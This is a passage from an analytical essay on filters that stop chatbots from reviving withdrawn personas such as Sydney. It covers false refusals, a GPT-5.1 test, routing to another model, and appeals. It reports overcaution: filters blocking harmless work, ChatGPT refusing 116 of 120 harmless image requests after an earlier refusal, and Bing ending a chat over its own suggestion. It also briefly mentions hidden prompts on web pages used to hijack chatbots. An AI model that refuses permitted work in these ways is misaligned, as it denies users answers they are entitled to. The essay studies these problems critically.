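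Anthropic later cut wrong refusals on biology by about 85%, according to *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards to Reduce False Refusals*. This suggests that a deployer can repair a bad filter within months, though we can't tell from the percentage how many mistakes remain. In its system card (a published safety report) for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". The company chose a wide safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. The return of a withdrawn persona would rarely justify such a wide margin.

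Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports very low rates of over-refusal when the model used its own judgement on questions about usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. These rates can't be compared directly with the complaints, which concern different subjects. They are still a reason to let the model judge what a user wants from a transcript, and to use the matcher mainly to alert the model.

### When one refusal spreads

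A refusal can affect more than the message that caused it. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, tested this by hand on November 14, 2025, using ChatGPT's web interface running GPT-5.1. In each of 30 conversations, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the text, which it refused to do. DeVilling then asked for a new picture of the room that didn't copy the photograph. ChatGPT refused again, although in early trials it had sometimes suggested that alternative itself.

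After the two refusals, each conversation continued with the same five harmless requests. Four were for pictures: a modern kitchen, a cosy bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. The fifth was for a short program to calculate mortgage payments. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 picture requests. It refused none of the 40 picture requests in ten control conversations, which began with the harmless requests. It wrote the program every time in both groups.

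The difference is far too large to be chance. But the control conversations contained neither an uploaded photograph nor a refusal, so the study can't show which of them caused the difference. A third group, in which the user uploads the same photograph and asks a permitted question about it, would have helped separate the two. DeVilling found no sign that the effect wore off within ten minutes, but systematic timing records are missing for the first 20 conversations. The study covers one product on one day, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since.

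DeVilling suggests two possible explanations. ChatGPT may set a flag after a violation that blocks all later pictures in the conversation, or its picture filter may recheck the whole conversation and treat each new request as part of the old one. Either mechanism could affect people who quote personas. A novelist who pasted a Sydney transcript at the start of a long working session might lose the answers to later questions too. If the filter rechecked the full history with every message, the transcript would trigger it each time, even after the novelist had moved on to a different chapter.

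Starting a new conversation cleared the problem, and DeVilling saw no sign of growing suspicion toward the account. But ChatGPT attributed the refusals to earlier messages in only 13 of the 30 conversations and suggested a new chat in only four, so other users would have had to work out the solution themselves. A persona filter should therefore act on one message at a time and ignore a transcript it has already handled, unless the replies start to sound like the persona.

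### Matching the response to the certainty

Let B be the benefit of acting on a real attempt, and C the cost of acting on a wrong flag. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if

precision × B > (1 − precision) × C

At a precision of 0.9%, acting on a detector's flags is worthwhile only if a correct response prevents at least 111 times as much damage as a mistake does. At 90%, acting is worthwhile even if a mistake does almost nine times as much damage as a correct response prevents. A deployer that can't improve its detector can still reduce the damage from mistakes by choosing a milder response.

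| Response | What a wrongly flagged user loses | What happens in a real attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer about the text without taking the role | Almost nothing, unless they wanted dialogue | The user gets commentary instead of the character |
| Restate the model's own identity and continue | A moment's reading, or the mood of a story | Some of the old manner may survive, but not the claim to be the old persona |
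| Route to another model | Speed, ability or a familiar style | A model less prone to the role replies |
| Refuse the message | The answer, unless they reword the request | The user rewords it or goes elsewhere |
| End the chat | The answer and the context built up so far | The user starts again with the same text |
| Suspend the account | Saved conversations, paid access and perhaps other services | The user opens a new account or changes provider |

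The first response does so little harm because it gives most people who quote a persona what they wanted anyway. The mother gets an opinion on her son's conversations, and the moderator gets a translation. Its weakness is reliability, because the deployer would have to instruct the model to discuss the transcript without joining in, and a long transcript makes the model more likely to join in. Checking the output could catch these failures.

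Restating the model's identity resembles xAI's rule that Grok should present the identity it already knew. It may also help a user who believes the persona is a conscious being in hiding. For someone who has knowingly recreated a dead grandfather as a persona, one reminder is probably enough, and repeating it in every reply would be cruel.

Ending a chat is a blunt response. Bing ended a conversation with Alba over a question it had suggested. The damage from a wrong block also depends on what the user can do next. In August 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in extreme cases of persistent abuse. Users could immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so a mistake didn't destroy their work. Anthropic instructed the models not to end a conversation when someone might be in danger of harming themselves or others. The same exception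 should apply to chats with revived companions, since some people who paste in an old transcript are grieving.

Suspending an account is hard to justify on a match alone. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a million would make 36,500 mistakes a year. Suspension may also lock users out of the transcripts they were trying to use. If a company suspends people, it should do so for conduct that would be unacceptable even without the persona, such as planting hidden prompts on web pages to hijack other people's chatbots.

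### Sending the conversation to another model

Routing a blocked request to another model can do little harm when the user mainly wants an answer. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how Fable's filters made it impossible to ask the model about its own model card, the document that describes its abilities and risks. The filters were clearly wrong to treat discussion of a text as misuse. But Claude Opus 4.8 took over and did a fine job, whereas an outright refusal would have left the commentator without an answer.

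The same commentary argues that users should compare Fable with Opus, not with an unfiltered Fable. If Anthropic would not have released the model without filters, being switched to Opus 5% of the time is better than using Opus all the time. That is a fair defence of a filter against weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't apply to withdrawn personas, because a deployer can release a model without blocking Sydney.

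Routing does more harm when users care which model is answering, as GPT-4o's users did when ChatGPT began switching their emotional conversations to another model. Nick Turley said on X that ChatGPT chose a model separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that users could ask which model was active. Subscribers complained that they were paying for one model and getting another, that ChatGPT didn't show them when it switched, and that they couldn't turn the switching off. Some felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children.

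OpenAI's clinicians found that GPT-5 gave fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations, so a person in crisis may well benefit from the switch. But someone who mentions a bad day at work to a companion may find that its voice changes mid-conversation, which is the loss the #keep4o protesters complained about. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often the switch happens by mistake.

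Routing revived personas to another model would cause this problem in nearly every case, since people who revive a companion care about its voice. Journalists and moderators would hardly notice a switch. Routing therefore works well for false positives such as these, but for real attempts it amounts to a polite refusal. The fallback model also has to resist the persona better than the first model did. A cheaper or older model isn't necessarily safer, so the deployer would have to test it on the listed transcripts first.

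### Notice and appeal

Users can't correct a mistake they don't know about. According to the news report on Fable's blocked prompts, Anthropic had chosen to conceal interventions against the development of rival models. On June 11, 2026, the company began showing a notice when a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Tech Jack Solutions. It also began returning machine-readable refusal codes, so that a developer's software can distinguish a filter from a fault.

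A useful notice for a persona filter would be a short statement that the message contains part of a published Sydney transcript, so the assistant will discuss it but won't play the character. The notice should also make clear whether the restriction affects later messages. Detailed notices can help people get round a filter, but anyone pasting a Sydney transcript already knows what it is.

The deployer could add a button for users who are only quoting. Some people would press it dishonestly, but they would gain little if the model then discussed the text without playing the persona. The button would settle most mistakes within seconds. YouTube's timetable, which gives claimants 30 days to answer a dispute and seven to answer an appeal, would be too slow for someone in the middle of a conversation.

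Novelists and teachers who want the character itself would need a different exception, such as a fiction setting in which the model writes the persona's lines inside a story. Someone trying to bring the persona back could use that setting too, so the deployer would have to check for actual harm, such as encouragement of a user's delusions, instead of the persona's name.

Human review makes most sense for suspensions and other lasting penalties. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict content or suspend an account. Online platforms, apart from the smallest, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not decide them by automated means alone. It is less clear how far these rules cover a private conversation with a chatbot, but a deployer could follow them voluntarily.

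Appeal statistics are a poor guide to whether a filter works. Uploaders won two thirds of their disputes on YouTube in 2025, while Meta restored about 2.3% of the items that European users appealed in abuse cases in 2024. The Commission decided that it could not draw conclusions from such differences without knowing why companies reversed their decisions. A deployer would learn more by having people review a random sample of flags. A sample of 400 would measure precision to within about five percentage points. Because reviewers would be reading private conversations, the deployer should ask users for permission and allow for the possibility that those who agree are not typical.

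Reviewers will sometimes find that a bad list entry caused the wrong block, such as the transcript that contains a newspaper article. When YouTube removes a bad reference file, it releases every claim that depended on the file, including those that nobody disputed. A persona filter could likewise lift every restriction an entry had caused when the entry is deleted, so that even users who never appealed would get their conversations back.
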